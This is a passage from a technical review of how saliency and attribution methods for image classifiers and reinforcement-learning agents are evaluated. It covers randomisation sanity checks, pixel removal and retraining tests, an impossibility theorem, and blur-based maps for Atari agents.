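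They then randomised the weights from the last layer down. Because a random last layer sometimes only flipped the sign of a map, they compared the original with both the new map and an inverted copy, and kept the higher SSIM. For one group of methods, including guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were randomised. The rank-one theorem doesn't explain why these two methods fail, because their nonlinear backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues refer instead to Nie and colleagues' image-recovery analysis.

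Some repairs only hide the problem. One popular method uses ordinary relevance propagation in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. Randomizing the upper layers of VGG-16 changes this method's maps, but those layers can only brighten or dim regions of the map, not change the details within them.

### Why DeepLIFT is an exception

Of the methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT passed. Sixt and colleagues attribute this to how it handles negative contributions. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions, but contributions can move between them, since a negative contribution that passes back through a negative weight becomes positive.

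To test this explanation, they built a version of DeepLIFT that kept the two totals from mixing. The backward pass then split into two independent chains, and both converged, as the theory predicted. This is good evidence that the mixing matters, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

Negative entries can stop signals from aligning even in the two-unit example. If the second column of the matrix is (−0.4, 0.6) instead of (0.3, 0.7), two signals that start at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers.

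The result is less surprising for the Rescale rule, which keeps every weight with its sign, so we have no more reason to expect it to converge than the gradient. Basic relevance propagation didn't converge either, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method because it equals gradient × input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT is therefore an exception only among the methods they class as modified. Passing the test shows that the upper layers affect a DeepLIFT map, but not that the map assigns each pixel the right contribution.

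### The influence of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that trained and random networks may produce similar maps because of the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. If both maps highlight it, both may be correct, and we can't judge the method by their similarity. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one centred object.

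In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore recommend comparing trained and random networks across several tasks. They designed three in which a trained network should look somewhere a random one wouldn't:

- They erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect whether half the digit was missing.
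- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both were 99% accurate.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the same group of five classes, so the network had to ignore the other picture. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

On these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks looked clearly different. For the paired pictures, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both pictures. Input gradients gave the same result.

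This counters the claim that guided backpropagation's maps never depend on training. But it doesn't show that the maps depend on the upper layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with networks whose weights were all random. The convolutional layers may have stopped responding to the baboon after training, which would remove its outline from the map regardless of the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye from a few examples. They accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

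### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder and colleagues noticed that the weight test and occlusion tests give conflicting results. On three ImageNet networks, guided backpropagation did worse than input gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients when they randomised the weights, but better than all three when they blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured the fall in the network's output. They give two reasons why the weight test could be misleading.

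The first is that it rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose a method always displays the same fixed picture, with a variance of 0.01, and adds noise with a variance of 0.03 that changes with the weights. The covariance is 0.01 and each map's total variance is 0.04. If C is 0.0009, this factor is about 0.26, compared with 1 without the noise. The method now seems sensitive to the weights, although the only recognisable part of its map never changes. Gradient maps contain a lot of noise, so some of their good performance may come from this effect.

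The second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after the randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the 12th layer of VGG-16, features such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant. In residual networks, skip connections also carry information past the randomised weights. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones.

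Strong signals also tend to stay important under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that a group of weak inputs makes a larger positive contribution to a unit than a group of strong ones. If the groups are the same size and every strong input is at least 10 times as large as any weak one, this chance is at most about 3%. So regions with strong activity in the last unrandomised layer will usually dominate the map, whatever weights come after it.

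They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This weakens the ranking but doesn't change the finding that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the class. The earlier comparisons of guided maps for two classes involve no random weights, and noise can't explain why those maps are so similar, because it would make them less alike.

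### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the weight test to deal with these objections. Their first version averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise in the maps. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that no trained layers remain below the random ones.

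The averaging made gradient maps look considerably less sensitive to the weights, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but barely changed the results for guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, and guided backpropagation still does poorly on this version of the test.

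The second version avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes after one randomises the whole network:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the random network's map, and ξ is the entropy of a map's values, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels whose values fall in the i-th interval. For example, if the original map has 70% of its pixels in one interval and 10% in each of three others, its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over the four intervals, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A higher score is better, since a faithful map should become more disordered when the network is randomized.

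Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on two ImageNet networks and on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was consistently the best, and no method's maps became as disordered as a random map. These results don't support a fixed ranking, and they don't settle whether guided backpropagation's maps depend on what the network learned. The entropy score also ignores where the values are, so moving every bright pixel would leave it unchanged. The test therefore can't show whether a map still outlines the same object.

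Zheng, Sang and Xu defend guided maps differently in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025). They extend Nie and colleagues' result to a wider range of random weights and to several other methods, including positive-only relevance propagation. All these methods drop negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the signal at each layer more similar to that layer's activity and eventually to the image. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which input information the network uses, rather than how much each pixel contributes to the output. On this view, guided maps may be useful even though they don't score the evidence for a class.

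### Different measures, different verdicts

Researchers still use the weight test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end, so two papers that report the test may have measured different things. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic because of the test's known shortcomings.

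The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. *Playing the network backward* applies the weight test to LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions of an image by changing them and observing the output. When all of VGG-16's weights were randomised, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was low, but the correlation of their edges was about 0.86. Both methods divide the image into regions before running the network, so the borders don't move when the scores change.

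Cosine similarity can be just as misleading for maps without negative values. Two-pixel maps with scores of (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the pixels in opposite order. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a case from a medical image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the weights hardly mattered.

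## Do the maps find the inputs that matter?

A saliency map can depend on everything a network has learned and still highlight the wrong pixels. To check whether the highlighted pixels matter, researchers remove the parts of an image that the map ranks highest and measure how much the network's output falls. In other tests, they design the training data so that they know which pixels a good map should highlight.

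### Pixel-flipping

Bach and colleagues introduced the basic removal test, pixel-flipping, for images whose pixels have only two values. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked square with random colours and run the network again.
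3. Continue down the ranking for 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the image.

If f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the network's output after k replacements, the map's result is the average fall over all L steps:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L

Suppose the output starts at 10 and two maps rank the same three squares differently. Perturbing the squares in the first map's order lowers the output to 6, 5 and 4, which gives an AOPC of 3.75. The second map's order lowers it to 9, 8 and 4, which gives 2.25. Both end at 4, but the first map scores higher because it ranked the important square first.

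Samek and colleagues compared input gradients, DeconvNet and relevance propagation with a random order, using 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. Relevance propagation did best on all three datasets, followed by DeconvNet and then input gradients, which did worse than the random order on SUN397. A network trained on MIT Places classified both collections of scenes, so they suspect that its derivatives are less informative on images unlike its training data.

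However, the test doesn't suit gradients, because replacing a square with random colours is a large change in an arbitrary direction, while a gradient describes the effect of small changes. Samek and colleagues accept that gradients address a slightly different problem.

Pixel-flipping is also a weak test of whether a map is specific to one class. It tracks the score of the predicted class, and many photographs show a single object, so a map that outlines the object will do well whichever class it is meant to explain. One of the successful versions of relevance propagation used α = 2 and β = −1. Sixt and colleagues later found that with this setting the backward signal loses most of its information about the class.

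The most serious problem, which also affects occlusion, is that a photograph with dozens of noisy squares is unlike the training images, so the output may fall for that reason alone. Comparing the result with one from adding the squares in random order helps only partly, since noise may be more disruptive in some places than in others.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

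### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed to retrain the network after every removal, a procedure they call ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average the results.

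The better the map, the more accuracy should fall. For comparison, two baselines rank the pixels without using the network, one at random and the other with an edge detector.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would with a good ranking, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

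They ran the full test on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of food) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, after each removal.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 65.9 |
| Input gradient | 72.9 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 66.8 |
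| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 60.3 | 41.6 | 29.5 | 11.1 |

Removing the pixels that gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients ranked highest usually lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues write that this holds on every dataset, whatever fraction of pixels is removed. But in their figures, removing the top 10% of pixels ranked by guided backpropagation lowered accuracy slightly more than removing a random 10% on all three datasets.

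Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than plain gradients at finding the pixels that matter. After the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed, networks still reached 83.1% accuracy on Food 101, compared with 84.5% on intact images. Removing the same share by plain gradients lowered accuracy to 78.4%, and removing it at random lowered accuracy to 68.4%. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across those copies.

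The three basic methods did poorly in large part because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, which put pixels with large negative values last. In a companion experiment, they kept the highest-ranked 10% of pixels and removed the rest. With guided backpropagation, the retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for a random 10%. When they instead removed the highest-ranked 90%, leaving only the lowest-ranked 10%, the retrained network reached 70.4%. Both ends of the ranking therefore carry more information than random pixels, and the least informative pixels lie in the middle, where the values are close to zero.

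Squaring the values before ranking puts both large positive and large negative values at the top. With this change, all three methods did slightly better than random. Simonyan and colleagues' input-gradient maps use absolute values, which give the same ranking as squares, so it seems fair to say that their maps also did slightly better than random in this test, rather than worse.

### Objections to retraining

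The retrained network is not the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the test therefore measures how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, rather than those a particular network uses. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The reply is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose a photograph has the same watermark in two corners and the original network uses only the left one. A perfect map highlights the left watermark, but a network retrained without it learns to use the right one, and accuracy stays the same.

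When features are correlated, equally good models can rely on them to different degrees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of all the features can then be both faithful to each model and stable across the models. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two networks trained on the same photographs may well depend on different pixels.

The replacement colour may also reveal what the image shows. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) mentions several studies that found problems with replacing pixels with a fixed value. For example, if a map traces the outline of a bird, painting those pixels grey leaves a grey outline from which a new network could learn to recognise the bird. This might be one reason guided backpropagation, whose maps resemble line drawings, did so poorly.

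Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the test favours blurry maps. Processing maps in ways that used neither the network nor the data often improved their results. A better result therefore doesn't prove that a map contains more information about the network, since such processing can't add any. The pattern appeared on three datasets and in ROAD, a later variant of the test.

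A likely reason is that a network can estimate an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a solid block. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Their random ranking also scatters the removed pixels, so it can't show how much of the two methods' success comes from removing compact regions. Measuring that would require a control that removes compact regions at random.

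*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports one of the few retraining tests that include a method based on DeepLIFT (DeepSHAP). On CIFAR-10, removing pixels selected by DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and the paper's own method, InputIBA, did much better. But Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and smoothing the InputIBA maps raised their results to about Grad-CAM's level. DeepSHAP's poor result may therefore be partly due to its grainy maps.

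### Sensitivity-n

Removal tests of this kind use only the order of the pixels. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test of the scores themselves. A method satisfies their property, Sensitivity-n, if for every set A of n features the scores add up to the fall in output when one removes that set:

Σ Rᵢ (over the features in A) = S(x) − S(x with the features in A set to zero)

This is the definition of occlusion when n = 1, and completeness with a reference of zero when n is the total number of features.

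No method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't describe effects that depend on which other features are present. In the one-ReLU network, for example, Sensitivity-1 requires the occlusion scores of 12 and −3, which add up to 9, but Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 12.

Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how close each method comes. For each image and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 samples per dataset and varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features. The networks classified digits, CIFAR-10 images, ImageNet photographs and film reviews.

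Occlusion was best for small sets, as its definition suggests, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation for measuring the joint effects of many features. The same test also showed that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule closely matched integrated gradients, except on the LSTM. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. That network behaved almost linearly, with each word adding its own amount to the output.

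The results on the simpler networks also show that negative scores, which mark evidence against a class, can be accurate. The correlation came close to 1 for at least some set sizes, which would be unlikely if the scores often had the wrong sign. But the signs were often wrong on Inception V3, so a blue patch on a DeepLIFT map of a photograph does not reliably mark evidence against the class.

The test sets half the pixels to zero, which creates images as unfamiliar as those in pixel-flipping, and Ancona and colleagues didn't retrain the network. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every score wouldn't change a method's result, even though the scores would no longer add up to anything meaningful. The test also leaves out the other two main methods, absolute input gradients (which have no signs) and guided backpropagation, so it compares DeepLIFT only with its close relatives.

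### Planted backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, avoided removing inputs by deliberately training a network to rely on the background instead of the animal. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained the network to tell birds from dogs. To confirm that it had learned the backgrounds, they showed it skies and forests without animals. It labelled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training.

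A faithful map for this network should highlight the background. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on 190 images by comparing each map with two targets, using structural similarity, the same index as in the randomisation tests. The fixed target marks the whole background and none of the animal. The adjusted target weights this mask by the map that the same method produces for the background alone.

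| Method | Similarity to the fixed target | Similarity to the adjusted target |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a misleading background. Random noise scored almost zero, so the maps clearly contain some of the right structure, but noise is an easy baseline to beat. Bamboo stalks have sharp edges whether or not a dog stands in front of them, so an edge detector would probably match its own adjusted target well too. Guided backpropagation may score highly only because it picks out edges. A stricter test would check whether the maps shift to the animal in a network that ignores the background.

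The choice of target also changes the ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the most successful methods in the retraining test, rank last against the fixed target and first against the adjusted one. DeepLIFT was not among the 15 methods tested.

In another test with a planted fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared the maps for these images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps offered little help in finding the wrong labels.

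They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and one kind of map, then said, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend the classifier for sale.

| Median rating | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classifier | 4 | 4 | 3 |
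| Classifier that relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the background classifier highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. With integrated gradients, the median rating for the background classifier was the same as for the normal one.

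In these experiments the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that maps often confirm a misleading signal that someone suspects, but seem poor at revealing an unexpected one. This is a serious limitation, because a developer who already suspects that the model relies on the background can change the background and see whether the prediction changes, without using a map.

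### An impossibility theorem

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan, and the applicant wants to know whether a higher credit score would help. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the credit score a contribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a positive contribution to infer that a higher score would raise the output can be no better than guessing.

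Their theorem concerns methods with two properties. One is completeness. The other is linearity, which here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary in a range around its current value, and some of the reference values lie within that range but outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about.
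- The class of possible models is rich enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the neighbourhood, and to follow straight lines of any slope outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now let a user apply any rule that looks only at the contributions and decides whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let p be the rule's chance of recognising a rising model in the worst case, and q its chance of recognising a falling one in the worst case. Then

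p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0. No rule based on the contributions can guarantee a total above 1. The same bound applies to other pairs of local behaviours, such as whether or not the output changes with the feature.

For a function of a single input x, with x = 1 and a reference of 0, completeness requires x's contribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, whatever the function does in between.

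| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Contribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The contribution of x is the same for the top three functions, but raising x slightly raises the output of one, lowers that of another and leaves the third unchanged. For the last function, the contribution is zero although the output rises with x. A contribution of zero therefore doesn't imply that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

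Bilodeau and colleagues prove the result for integrated gradients and Shapley values, but the same argument works for DeepLIFT. The functions in the table are small ReLU networks with one input, so the Rescale rule must assign the whole change in output to that input. The argument extends to more inputs if each has its own branch of the network.

The theorem doesn't apply to input gradients because they aren't complete. They give the correct slope in all four rows, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always distinguishes a feature the output responds to from one it hardly responds to. Guided backpropagation isn't complete either, but it lacks this guarantee because its values can have the wrong sign even for tiny changes.

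Contributions are still valid despite the theorem. In the table, a contribution of 1 correctly predicts what happens to the output if x returns to 0. But contribution and sensitivity can differ, as in the investment example at the start, so it is a mistake to use a contribution to measure sensitivity.

### How often the inference fails

A worst-case theorem doesn't settle how ordinary networks behave, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions often fail even on very simple models. One example is the family of functions a·x² − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the reference values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The slope is 2a − 1 and the contribution is a/4 − 1, so their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. If a is 1, for example, the contribution is −0.75 even though the output rises with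 x there.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables of measurements and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether each method could predict which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

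Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every case. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is hard to apply to normal use of saliency maps because each question concerned a single pixel, while people usually want to know about a region, such as a face or a watermark. A map may be informative about a region even if its individual pixels are unreliable.

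Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and answering it by running the model on altered inputs. If there is a limit to how fast the output can change, each additional run shrinks the chance of missing a real effect by a constant factor. They calculate that for a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% probability, and without any false alarms, whether 5% changes in the pixels can alter the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels because the guarantee covers every combination of changes. A narrower question, such as whether replacing the watermark with a particular clean patch changes the prediction, takes only one additional run.

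## Saliency maps for reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation at each step, such as a video-game frame, and chooses an action. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible rather than to match labelled examples. Agents that play from the screen are usually convolutional networks, so researchers could apply saliency methods to them almost unchanged. However, an agent may have several outputs worth explaining, and it usually needs more than one frame as input.

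### Which output to explain

An agent's policy gives a probability for each action, which a softmax computes from one logit per action. Its value V(s) is an estimate of the total future reward from the current state s, with later rewards counting for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same estimate on the assumption that the agent takes action a next. The advantage is the difference between the two:

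A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Some agents compute only Q-values and take the action with the highest one. Actor-critic agents have a policy output, the actor, and a value output, the critic.

Suppose an agent steers a submarine that is short of oxygen and close to a shark, and that it goes left or right equally often. The derivatives might be:

| Output | Oxygen bar | Shark |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of going left | 5 | 0.5 |
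| Q-value of going right | 5 | −0.5 |
| Value | 5 | 0 |
| Advantage of going left | 0 | 0.5 |

More oxygen raises the Q-values of both directions equally, so it can't affect the choice between them. Yet the oxygen bar would be ten times as bright as the shark on a map of the Q-value for going left. The imbalance could be large in real agents. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the average state value in the submarine game Seaquest was about 15, while the best action's Q-value exceeded the second-best action's by only about 0.04 on average.

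The state value is common to the Q-values of all actions, like the function g that one can add to every class score of a classifier without changing its predictions. But g is arbitrary, whereas training pushes Q-values towards the rewards the agent actually receives, so their common part shows what makes the situation good or bad. To find out why the agent chose one action over another, one should explain the advantage or the difference between the two actions' scores. The logits of a policy can contain an arbitrary common part, as in a classifier.

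### Frames and memory

A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from pixels, receives a stack of recent frames. Its input gradient has one map per frame, and adding these maps can erase important information. For example, if a unit estimates a ball's speed by subtracting its previous position from its current one, the derivatives for the two positions are −1 and 1, which add up to zero even though the unit depends on both positions.

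In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) avoid this by showing only the gradients for the latest frame, but the viewer then doesn't see how earlier frames affected the output.

Other agents receive one frame at a time and store information about earlier ones in an LSTM. Such an agent may have computed the ball's path several frames ago, so covering the ball in the current frame might change nothing, even though the agent's action depends on where the ball is.

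For video, the brightness of the maps also depends on whether each frame is scaled separately or all frames share one scale. Suppose the largest derivative is 0.01 in a quiet frame and 1 in a frame just before a collision. Scaling each map separately makes the brightest pixel look equally important in both. Rosynski and colleagues found that separate scaling made guided backpropagation maps flicker, while using one scale for the whole video gave smoother transitions and kept the differences between frames visible.

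### Input gradients on Atari agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey and critique of saliency maps for agents, credits Wang and colleagues with extending gradient maps to deep reinforcement learning. Papers in this field often call them Jacobian maps, after the general name for a table of derivatives. Wang and colleagues wanted to see what the two halves of their new design, the dueling network, had learned. After shared convolutional layers, this network splits into a value stream and an advantage stream, which it combines as

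Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − average of A over all actions]

Without the subtraction, the network could add any amount to V and take the same amount from every A without changing the Q-values.

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Wang et al., 2016) computes the absolute gradients of the value stream and of the advantage stream's highest output, and overlays each in red on frames from the racing game Enduro. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map was almost empty when the road ahead was clear, but highlighted a car directly in front of the player. This makes sense, because the choice of steering matters only when a collision is near. But the evidence is two moments from one game, and an almost empty map is informative only if both maps use the same brightness scale.

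The value stream outputs the average of the Q-values rather than the value of the state, because the term in brackets averages to zero over the actions. If the Q-values are 10, 4 and 1, the output is 5, although an agent that takes the best action can expect 10. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the streams are off by a constant, and accept this because training is more stable. Any function common to all the raw outputs of the advantage stream disappears in the subtraction, so the gradients of those outputs may highlight pixels that have no effect on the Q-values. Taking the gradient after the subtraction would avoid this.

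Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used gradient maps to study the value predictions of DQN agents. In Seaquest, the player earns points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers, but the agent rarely collected divers. They show three frames with a diver in view. The diver is bright on the map in two of them, and in one of these the agent shoots at it. They conclude that the agent sometimes mistakes divers for enemies. The shooting is evidence for this, but the map alone can't support it, because an absolute gradient would be large whether the network treated the diver as a danger or as a prize.

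Zahavy and colleagues also found large gradients on the score display in several games. In Breakout, the player clears a wall of bricks worth 448 points, and then an identical wall appears. The best agents at the time scored about 450 of the possible 896 points, so they seemed to fail on the second wall. Only the score distinguishes the two screens, and the researchers suspect that agents rely on it too much. They suggest training an agent that can't see the score, but don't report doing so. Without such a test, the maps show that the value prediction is sensitive to the score, but not whether this sensitivity causes the failure.

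Later researchers applied the same technique to other games. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) shows absolute gradients of both the policy and the value for an agent in a shooting game. The maps are bright around the monster, which the paper takes as a sign of reasonable learning. However, an edge detector would also highlight the monster and little else in the scene, so the brightness may not reflect what the agent learned.

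### Blurring the frame

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) object in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that gradients can point to changes with no physical meaning. A gradient gives the direction in pixel space that raises an output fastest, and moving an image in that direction tends to make it unrealistic. In Pong, for example, such a change might brighten scattered pixels in the empty background, which never happens in the game.

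They instead blur a small region of the frame and measure how much the agent's output changes. To blur the region around position (i, j), they mix the frame I with a blurred copy of it:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + blur(I) · M

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. M is a soft round mask that is strongest at (i, j) and has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. If the region contains the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels and makes its position less certain. Unlike the grey square used in occlusion, the blur doesn't add a new object with sharp edges.

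The saliency of the region for the policy is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits:

S = ½ · ‖logits(I) − logits(I′)‖²

The critic's saliency score is half the squared change in its value estimate when part of the frame is altered. Greydanus and colleagues compute the actor's and critic's scores at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the resulting maps to the size of the frame. An 80-by-80 frame then needs 256 altered copies instead of 6,400, and each forward pass gives both scores. A video of 2,000 frames still takes about 514,000 forward passes, including one for each unaltered frame.

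The formula combines the changes for all actions, so it doesn't show which action a region supports. It can also assign saliency to a region that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose an agent has three actions:

| Frame | Logits for up, stay, down | Probabilities | Saliency of the blurred region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | |
| Ball blurred | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
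| Score display blurred | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.5 |

Blurring the ball makes the agent choose at random, while blurring the score display does not affect its choice. Yet the score display gets the higher saliency, because blurring it raises all three logits by 1. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring would fix this, giving a saliency of 1 for the ball and 0 for the score display. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities, but sharper maps are not necessarily more accurate.

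Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explain Your Move* that existing perturbation methods often highlight regions irrelevant to the action the agent took. Their method, SARFA, accounts for how changing the image affects the expected reward of that action relative to other actions.

Blurring leaves a uniform area unchanged, so the area gets no saliency, even if the agent relies on it being empty. DeepLIFT likewise gives no saliency to pixels that match its reference. A blurred ball, like bright specks in the background, never appears in Pong, so blurring reduces the problem of unrealistic images but doesn't solve it.

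### Blur maps and gradient maps compared

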